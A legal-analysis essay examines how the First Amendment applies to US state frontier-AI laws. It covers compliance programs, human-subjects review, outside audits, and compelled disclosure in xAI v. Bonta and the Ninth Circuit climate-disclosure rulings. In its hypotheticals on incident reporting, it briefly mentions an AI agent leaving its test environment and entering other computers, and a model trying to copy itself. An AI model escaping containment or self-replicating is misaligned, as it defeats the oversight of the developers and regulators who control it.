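In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the ACLU challenged the Bank Secrecy Act under the First Amendment, arguing that bank records could expose its members and supporters. The Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping rules against other objections and found the First Amendment claim premature. The case concerned records and reports, not the duty to have a compliance program, which came later.

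A compliance program is also less restrictive than a license. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approve drugs and reactors, which is why Mark and Scher use them as models for approving AI releases. But the agencies' quality rules are separate from the approval requirement, so a state can adopt similar written procedures, tests and audits for AI without requiring approval.

### Brokers and investment newsletters

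Rules for chemical plants are an imperfect precedent for a company that makes a chatbot, because a chemical plant's product isn't language. Rules for stockbrokers and investment advisers are a closer precedent, because customers pay brokers and advisers largely for what they say.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, SEC-supervised body that oversees brokers, requires firms to have written supervisory procedures and to review employees' correspondence. A qualified supervisor must generally approve advertisements and other material for retail investors before the firm uses them. The material must be fair and balanced and may not contain exaggerated claims.

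Those rules depend on content, yet they have survived for reasons that would not all help an AI law. Much of the material they cover is advertising, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than other speech, and misleading advertising gets no protection. Courts have also generally treated FINRA as a private organization, which the First Amendment does not bind. California could not use that second reason to defend a statute its own attorney general enforces.

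*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) suggests a limit on the power to regulate advisers. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of several offenses, including taking a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the First Amendment question. It read the Investment Advisers Act to exclude publishers who offer the same impersonal advice to every subscriber and do not manage anyone's money.

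Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, would have decided the case under the First Amendment. In his view, someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client is practicing a profession, and the government may license the profession even though the work is talk. Without that relationship, he reasoned, a licensing rule restricts speech. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal trial judge followed this reasoning and held that the government could not require publishers of impersonal commodity-trading advice to register as advisers.

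A chatbot doesn't fit either of White's categories well. It answers one person's question, as a broker does, but its developer usually hasn't agreed to manage that person's affairs and may know nothing about the person. The Supreme Court has also refused, most recently in *Chiles*, to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. The broker rules therefore support a duty to supervise a chatbot that a brokerage uses to advise its customers, but they offer little support for making a developer approve everything a general-purpose model might generate.

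### Human-subjects review: approval before research begins

Universities are a closer comparison for a protocol duty that begins before training, because many researchers must get a written plan approved before they start work. The federal government developed this system after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The main regulation, the Common Rule, covers human-subjects research that federal agencies conduct or support.

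Each research institution typically sets up an institutional review board, which can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought. Most universities require the same approval for research without federal money, according to the association. Scholars who disobey can lose funding, degrees or promotions, according to *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of the rules.

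The law professor Philip Hamburger considers this system unconstitutional. In *The New Censorship* (2004), he compares it to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, where printers needed an official's permission before publishing. He thinks licensing is worse than other restraints, including court orders against publication, because it teaches people that they need permission to speak.

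Hamburger accepts that the government may license conduct and products, including drugs, so his argument depends on showing that the Common Rule is about speech. The rule defines research as a "systematic investigation" designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge." A government report behind the rule describes such knowledge as expressed in "theories, principles, and statements of relationships." He concludes that a project is subject to review because the researcher plans to say something general.

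He also gives examples of boards that interfered with what academics asked or wrote. Boards often asked to see interview questions in advance and then held researchers to them, so researchers could not follow up on unexpected answers. At the University of Illinois, a professor wrote an essay about teaching creative writing and disguised his students' names. The board accused him of bad research practices for not getting the students' permission, then backed down after his colleagues defended him.

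Some of these examples are now dated because a 2017 revision of the Common Rule excluded journalism, oral history, biography and similar work about particular people (Student Press Law Center, *Federal rule change frees student journalists from Institutional Review Board requirements*, 2017). The revision addressed part of Hamburger's complaint, but critics can now object that an anthropologist may need approval to ask a question that a journalist can ask freely.

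### Replies to Hamburger

The law professor Richard Epstein replied that the rules protect health and safety and burden speech only incidentally. He also noted that the government was attaching conditions to its own research grants. Hamburger (2007), in *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?*, answered that boards protect people mostly by changing what researchers say, which he estimated they did at least 100,000 times a year. That estimate is rough. Defenders reply that most changes concern consent forms, but Hamburger considers those forms part of the problem because boards use them to restrict the research.

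He argued that federal grant conditions had made board approval the accepted standard of care for research, so a university that skipped it risked losing a negligence suit, even over a project with no federal money. His argument is about what the First Amendment ought to forbid, and he wrote that he was not predicting how a lawsuit would end. He also wrote that the Supreme Court's doctrine had made the review system look legitimate.

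Most frontier AI laws could not rely on the grant argument, because they bind companies that have not asked the state for money. Some research laws could not rely on it either. Chen (2015), in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws*, notes that New York, Virginia and Maryland have statutes that require review of some privately funded research. In New York, a violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $2,000.

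Chen takes a middle position and compares research review with parade permits. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule because officials could consider only the time, place and manner of a parade. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it rejected a system that let officials decide which views people could express in the street. Chen thinks the Common Rule gives review boards too much discretion, but that the government could fix this by limiting them to protecting participants. He would keep review because researchers have a personal interest in finishing their projects and cannot always be trusted to put participants first.

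This position is the most useful for AI legislation because it depends on how much discretion officials have, which a legislature can control. An official who could reject a developer's protocol for any reason would have the same kind of power as the officials in *Cox v. Louisiana*. Limiting the official to checking whether the protocol covers weapons tests and the security of the weights would leave much less room to punish a developer for the views in its model's output.

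### Issak v. University of Tennessee

Hamburger's theory is now before a court. Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology at the University of Tennessee, sued in June 2025 after the university's board repeatedly refused to approve her project to interview Ethiopian women who work as servants in the United Arab Emirates. According to the National Law Review's *NCLA Sues University of Tennessee*, her lawyers come from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which Hamburger founded and runs. The group's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) asks the court to stop the university from enforcing the review requirement and to award Issak $1 from each official she sued in their personal capacity.

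Issak's main argument, in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiff’s Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2025), relies on *Holder*. She needs approval because she plans to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which she can do only by communicating it. She could ask the same women the same questions without approval if she were writing an oral history. Her lawyers also cite *Sorrell* and *Arkansas Writers' Project* because the rule treats people differently based on what they intend to do with information.

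In its *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the university answers that review depends on the risks and purpose of an investigation, not on the resulting dissertation. Issak could write a dissertation full of general conclusions without review if she used anonymous data that someone else had already collected. The university also points to the danger for the women, because their right to stay in the country depends on their employers and Issak plans to study how they resist those employers.

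*Chiles* makes the university's position harder to defend. The university says it regulates conduct and therefore wants rational-basis review, but an interview consists of talk, with no separate physical act like the surgery that accompanies a doctor's warnings. The university has a better chance under intermediate scrutiny, where it can rely on the danger to the women. It can also argue that a university may supervise research students conduct in its name, an argument a state could not use against an AI company.

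The trial is set for May 2027, according to The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to 'cultural appropriateness'* (2026), and no ruling on the First Amendment claim was known as of early December 2026. In the James G. Martin Center's *A Little-Known Lawsuit May Weaken University Ethics Boards*, the psychologist Russell Warne calls the case the first court test of the theory. He adds that if Issak wins, boards would still oversee drug trials and other research that does more than ask questions.

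An older ruling shows that funding research does not give the government unlimited control over what scientists publish. Stanford University sought a federal contract to work on an artificial heart device, but the contract would have required the government's permission to publish preliminary results. In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that condition unconstitutional, reasoning that the First Amendment protects scientific debate as it protects political debate. However, the condition restricted publication and did not regulate the safety of Stanford's experiments.

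Even if Issak wins, her argument would not easily extend to SB 53. Whether a developer must adopt a framework depends on its revenue and the computation it uses, and it would need one even if it never published what it had learned. A law that required permission for "research into recursive self-improvement" would be more vulnerable. If the law covered mathematical papers and discussions among scientists, whether they needed permission would depend on the knowledge they were seeking, which is Hamburger's complaint about the Common Rule. A state could reduce the problem by regulating the training run and not the papers.

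### What unchallenged practice proves

An earlier case does not bind a court on a question that nobody raised in it. The Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Fall* (1925) that questions which "merely lurk in the record" do not become precedents. So the fact that the Bank Secrecy Act's compliance rules have been in force for a long time is not a ruling that they satisfy the First Amendment.

It is still useful to a judge. The law professor Frederick Schauer observed in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004) that securities, antitrust and many other laws routinely regulate words without anyone treating them as free speech questions. If a court applied heightened review whenever a rule required a company to write a procedure or keep a log, it would have to reconsider much of modern safety law, a result judges usually try to avoid.

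But companies may choose not to challenge these programs for reasons that have little to do with the Constitution. A bank that depends on its regulators' goodwill may prefer hiring more compliance staff to suing them. Many of the programs also predate *Sorrell* and *Reed*, which gave businesses stronger First Amendment arguments. And a nuclear plant's owner would struggle to argue that its welding procedures are expressive.

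The drug industry provides better evidence because parts of it have sued over speech. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising certain drugs that pharmacists mix to order. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out a sales representative's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses. The industry had capable lawyers and a strong financial motive to get rid of expensive rules, yet its well-known First Amendment victories concern what sellers may say about drugs, not duties to test batches and keep records of them. This suggests that lawyers saw little chance of persuading courts to treat the manufacturing rules as restrictions on speech.

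A rule that has long gone unchallenged under the First Amendment can suddenly face a lawsuit. Cities licensed tour guides as an ordinary business until guides in Washington and New Orleans sued. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down Washington's licensing rule, partly because the city had no good evidence that the rule solved a problem, while the Fifth Circuit upheld New Orleans's. Long-standing rules are least secure in businesses like tour guiding and counseling, where the work consists of talking. A frontier developer resembles a drug factory when it secures its model weights, but it resembles a tour guide when its model explains something to a customer.

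### Enforcing a developer's own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it adopts, so the constitutional question depends partly on which promise the state is enforcing.

Suppose a developer promises to keep its weights on isolated computers, test each model for weapons risks before release and store the results, and then does none of this. A case against it would resemble one against a drug manufacturer that ignored its own procedures. The broken promises don't concern what the model may tell the public, so the five compliance programs are good precedents, and a court would probably apply only rational-basis review.

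If the developer promised to filter out laboratory instructions for dangerous viruses and later removed the filter, the compliance programs would help the state less, because this promise does limit what people can read. The state would rely more on *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, where a newspaper could be held liable for breaking a voluntary promise. The state could also point out that a developer that comes to see the filter as censorship may revise its framework to drop the promise for the future.

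That answer works only if the developer chose the promise voluntarily. Hamburger's account of universities shows how a government can get restrictions by persuading private institutions to adopt them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If California's attorney general threatened to investigate every developer whose framework did not promise "balanced" answers about elections, the promise would in effect be a state rule.

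A voluntary promise could also spread through negligence law, as board approval did. SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. If four large developers promise to use a particular filter, a jury might find a fifth careless for not having one, even though no legislature required it. Negligence law normally develops this way for security measures, but if the measure limits a model's answers, the fifth developer could object that the state was imposing other companies' editorial choices on it.

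### Required outside audits

Audits are the least unusual part of Illinois's SB 315. Banks may test their anti-money-laundering programs with their own staff if the testers are independent, but public companies must hire outside accountants. An AI auditor has a similar job under SB 315 and, according to the law firm Akerman, gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

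Accountants, however, work from detailed professional standards, and a federal board inspects the firms that audit public companies. AI auditors have no comparable system. Akerman reports that two technology trade groups opposed the bill partly for this reason, and that one, TechNet, objected to "highly subjective determinations" by private auditors.

Subjective judgments are a constitutional problem mainly when they can stop someone from speaking. Under SB 315, a developer that receives a bad audit report may still release its model, although the attorney general may sue over the violations the auditor found. The audit therefore resembles a bank examination more than a review board's decision. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which raises a separate question about compelled speech.

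An audit's scope also limits which internal messages the auditor needs to read. An auditor who checks whether the company ran its promised weapons tests, for example, has little reason to read employees' arguments about how the model should discuss abortion. If the auditor demanded those messages, the company could object that they were not reasonably necessary under the statute, and a court might not need to reach the First Amendment question.

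The analysis would change if a legislature made a favorable audit a condition of release. A private auditor would then have the power of a review board, and the state could not avoid responsibility just because the auditor was not a government employee. Chen's limits on review boards would be a sensible template for such a law. The statute could list what the auditor may consider, exclude the model's opinions, and add safeguards like those *Freedman* required for film censorship. Those limits would not settle whether releasing a model is speech, but they would give the state a much better defense if a court decided that it was.

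## xAI v. Bonta: when a protocol must be written and published

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework as well as follow it, and publication raises a separate First Amendment problem. A company adopts a protocol by telling its staff what to do, such as keeping the weights on isolated computers. Those instructions are part of running the business, even if they are in writing. When the state makes the company describe the same precautions to the public, it makes the company speak on a subject the state has chosen.

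The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, so courts review a duty to write and publish a protocol as compelled speech. The state cannot argue, as the government did in *O'Brien*, that the effect on expression is incidental, because the law requires the statement itself. The state must justify what it makes the company say, even if the precautions described are plainly conduct. A state could therefore lose the power to make a developer publish how it protects its model weights and still be able to fine it for leaving them unprotected.

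The main AI case on this question is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November 2026.

### The standards for compelled speech

A law that makes someone say something specific is content-based, so courts start with strict scrutiny. They apply more lenient standards to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. One such standard is the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

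The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs. Under the test, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws survive this test.

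Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches, and some would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. Its requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices about abortion in pregnancy centers. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit later upheld a notice about cell phone radiation, but courts rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as sharply about catastrophic risk from AI.

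### What AB 2013 requires

Since January 1, 2026, California has required any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data or where it came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* that the law does not define how detailed the summary must be. The law also covers systems released as far back as 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no size threshold, so it binds small developers too.

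xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, it called AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement," according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and xAI has posted one as well.

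### The March 2026 ruling

On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He first concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech. Ninth Circuit precedent includes information about an actual or potential transaction in that category, even if, like the summaries, it doesn't offer anything for sale. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, a customer might want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data.

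xAI contended that California really wanted to influence what models say, and cited a statement about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

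Bernal was inclined to think the information was factual and uncontroversial. He still chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary.

California won narrowly. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later, because evidence might prove that the summaries were of little use or that a less extensive law would be enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order as saying that the company had so far relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals."

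A state defending a safety framework could use Bernal's reasoning about customers, though it fits less well. A hospital choosing a model may care how the developer tests it, but frontier AI laws mainly protect people who might die in an attack and never bought anything from the developer.

### The appeal

xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. According to the opposing brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit group, the company argues that the summaries propose no transaction and that it has no economic reason to publish them. The nonprofit answers that a tobacco company has no economic reason to print health warnings either. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they were arguing about trade secrets.

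xAI has a better argument about two of the 12 topics, which require a developer to explain how its data serves the system's "intended purpose" and why it cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees nothing controversial in either explanation. But xAI told a court in its Colorado suit that it makes such choices to keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking," which is a position in a public argument. A court could strike down those two items and leave the rest.

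California calls the summaries factual product disclosures that help people compare AI systems, and asks for a more lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports the state on the speech claim. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains the institute's view that courts should relax their review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute wants people to have this information "as both consumers and citizens." The reference to citizens could weaken the state's argument, because information that people want as citizens is harder to describe as commercial.

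At oral argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision as of November 28, and the law remains in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The panel could instead rule for xAI on narrower grounds, because the company's trade secret and vagueness claims depend more on the wording of AB 2013.

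### Drug prices and the Supreme Court

Both sides in the appeal are arguing partly over an Oregon law that makes drug companies report to a state agency when they raise the price of certain drugs by 10 percent or more in a year. The companies must give their costs, sales and profits, and explain what led to the increase. The agency posts the reports, except for trade secrets.

A trial judge declined to apply *Zauderer* because Oregon's law made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. He then struck down the reporting duty under *Central Hudson* because the state had not shown that the duty would directly advance its goals or was narrowly tailored to them. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information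 about particular products, and held that the duty passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea agreed about items such as past prices and sales revenue, but he thought the state could not make companies disclose their pricing strategy.

The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In June 2026 the Court invited the federal government to give its opinion, which suggests that the justices are seriously considering the case, according to *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (Morgan, 2026). xAI (2026) also filed a brief in the case, arguing that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle." If the justices agree with xAI, they could undermine Bernal's ruling without hearing an AI case.

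### Reports about other people's speech

California lost two cases in 2024 over laws that required companies to write reports about online content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged a law that made large platforms report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that the reports would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but distinguished these from the company's opinions about its policies and its reasons for them.

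*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because the state was making businesses give opinions on which content was harmful and then act on those opinions. The court added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. That remark helps a state that wants reports on whether a model can escape its developer's control. It is less helpful for reports on whether a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon, because that risk, like the risk to children, comes from content.

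### The climate ruling

On November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI argument, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report how climate change threatens their finances. The first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to estimates in the opinion reported by The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

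Under SB 253, Scope 1 emissions come from sources a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, heating and similar energy it buys. The Ninth Circuit majority treated reports on both as commercial speech, comparing them to product warnings for investors, and thought the reporting requirements would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. A state defending an AI disclosure law does not yet have comparable evidence that publishing safety plans makes models safer.

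Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers, customers and others the company does not control. The court applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report these emissions because the reports concern other people's conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect data from those third parties or rely on industry averages, and that the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the duty. California could have encouraged voluntary reports or produced its own estimates.

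SB 261 also failed. A climate-risk report requires a company to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The court described this as answering "a speculative and contested policy question." It suggested California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly.

The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, California could lose the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed. A legislature that mixes facts and forecasts in one AI law should state that each duty stays in force if a court strikes down the others.

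### What separates the duties that survived

| What the company must report | Level of review | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of its training data | Intermediate | In force during the appeal |
| Drug prices, costs and reasons for increases (Oregon) | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Intermediate | In force |
| Scope 3 emissions | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| Financial risk from climate change | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
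| How it defines and moderates hate speech and misinformation | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| The risk that children will see harmful content | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators in June to ask for facts rather than judgments, and the climate ruling mostly supports that advice. Two rows of the table do not fit it. The Scope 3 requirement failed even though it asks for numbers, because those numbers described other people's conduct and had too little to do with investors' decisions. Oregon's law survived even though it requires drug companies to give reasons. Those reasons concern the price of a product the company sells, which ties them closely to a transaction.

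A disclosure duty is easiest to defend if it covers facts about the company's own activities that customers or investors can use. It becomes harder to defend as the company has to predict more, rely more on what outsiders do, or take a position on a public controversy.

AB 2013 does fairly well by this measure, because a developer knows what it did with its data. xAI could reply that it did not create most of the data and may need a lawyer to say whether copyright protects it. But the law allows a general summary, so the comparison with Scope 3 is weak.

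### Four documents a frontier AI law might require

**Raw test results.** Suppose a developer must publish how many of 200 virology questions its model answered correctly and how often the model refused. These are past facts about the developer's own product, so they resemble Scope 1 emissions. Developers already publish many such results when they release new models, so it is hard to argue that the burden is severe. The state could weaken its position by choosing the labels. If a score above 150 had to appear under the heading "weapon of mass destruction risk," the developer would be publishing the state's conclusion and could cite the glyphosate cases.

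An incident report that states when an agent left its test environment and which computers it entered is also factual. Linking the report to a transaction is difficult, especially if the model was an internal prototype that nobody could buy. A state could argue that investors and business customers want to know about break-ins at a company they depend on. It could also point out that strict scrutiny for accident reports would endanger reporting rules in many other industries. SB 53 requires the developer to explain why an event counts as a critical safety incident, but that is a modest judgment about a past event.

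*X Corp.* supports the state's position because the court accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. A framework that names the computers holding a model's weights and the people who can shut the model down describes how the company operates. SB 53 also lets developers use their own words and redact trade secrets.

The same case helps a developer that objects to explaining why it changed its framework. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material change. If the developer dropped a safeguard because it thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated, the justification would be an opinion on a public controversy, much like the reasons for moderation policies that the court protected in *X Corp.* California would cite the Oregon drug case in reply, but that case concerned price increases, which are more closely connected to a sale than a disagreement about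 the future of AI is.

Illinois's requirement to publish a summary of an outside audit raises a different problem because the developer has to publish someone else's criticism of it, even though the findings may be factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges tend to be more cautious when a disclosure undercuts the company's message. The state could weaken this objection by publishing the summary itself.

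**A forecast of catastrophic risk** is the most exposed of the four to a First Amendment challenge. Suppose a developer must estimate the chance that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths in the next five years. The estimate would depend on guesses about future events, as a climate-risk report does, and on what third parties do, including terrorists, hospitals and rival developers, as Scope 3 emissions do. It would also commit the company to a position on how dangerous AI is. Some executives discuss that danger freely, but the First Amendment lets others decline to do so.

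California does not require a number like this, but SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Those summaries could fall on either side of the line. A summary stating that the model failed to copy itself in 40 attempts is close to a test result, while one explaining how society should weigh a small chance of disaster against a new model's benefits is close to the report in SB 261. A court could interpret the duty to require only the first kind, and regulators could make that easier by issuing a template limited to methods and findings.

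The climate ruling could make some disclosure rules harder to defend under the First Amendment than direct regulation, even when disclosure is less intrusive for companies. Legislators chose disclosure in SB 53 partly because it seemed milder than SB 1047's direct rules. But the court faulted SB 261 because the state could have regulated emissions directly. A developer could similarly argue that a state worried about stolen weights should require better security instead of a published forecast. A security rule is also more likely than a disclosure rule to count as regulating conduct rather than speech.

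### Does filing privately with an agency help?

A state might try to avoid these problems by requiring developers to send their documents only to an agency. SB 53 already does this for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal models, and exempts both from California's public records law.

A requirement to write a report is subject to the First Amendment even if the report stays confidential. The risk assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential, but the Ninth Circuit held that the state was still compelling businesses to create them. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring charities to give the attorney general a confidential list of their major donors. That case concerned freedom of association, but it shows that a filing requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the public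 is never supposed to see the filing.

A private filing reduces the burden. The developer does not have to criticize its own product in public, and neither competitors nor would-be attackers learn from its test results. That would help a state show that its duty is no more extensive than necessary. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI distinguishes Oregon's law from AB 2013 by arguing that drug companies report to the government. A state defending a confidential filing could cite that distinction against a developer, although Oregon's agency publishes most of what it receives.

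Secrecy also weakens the state's legal position. Judges have treated disclosures as commercial speech largely because customers or investors could use them. If only an official reads a report, the state needs another justification, such as an agency's need for facts to investigate accidents or enforce safety rules. That justification works well for raw test results and incident reports, and reasonably well for a description of procedures.

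It works poorly for a forecast, because an agency that has the developer's data does not need the developer's opinion on how likely a disaster is. The Ninth Circuit mentioned state-generated estimates as an alternative to Scope 3 reports, and the same approach is available for AI. Developers could file their test results and incident reports, and the agency could publish its own forecast.
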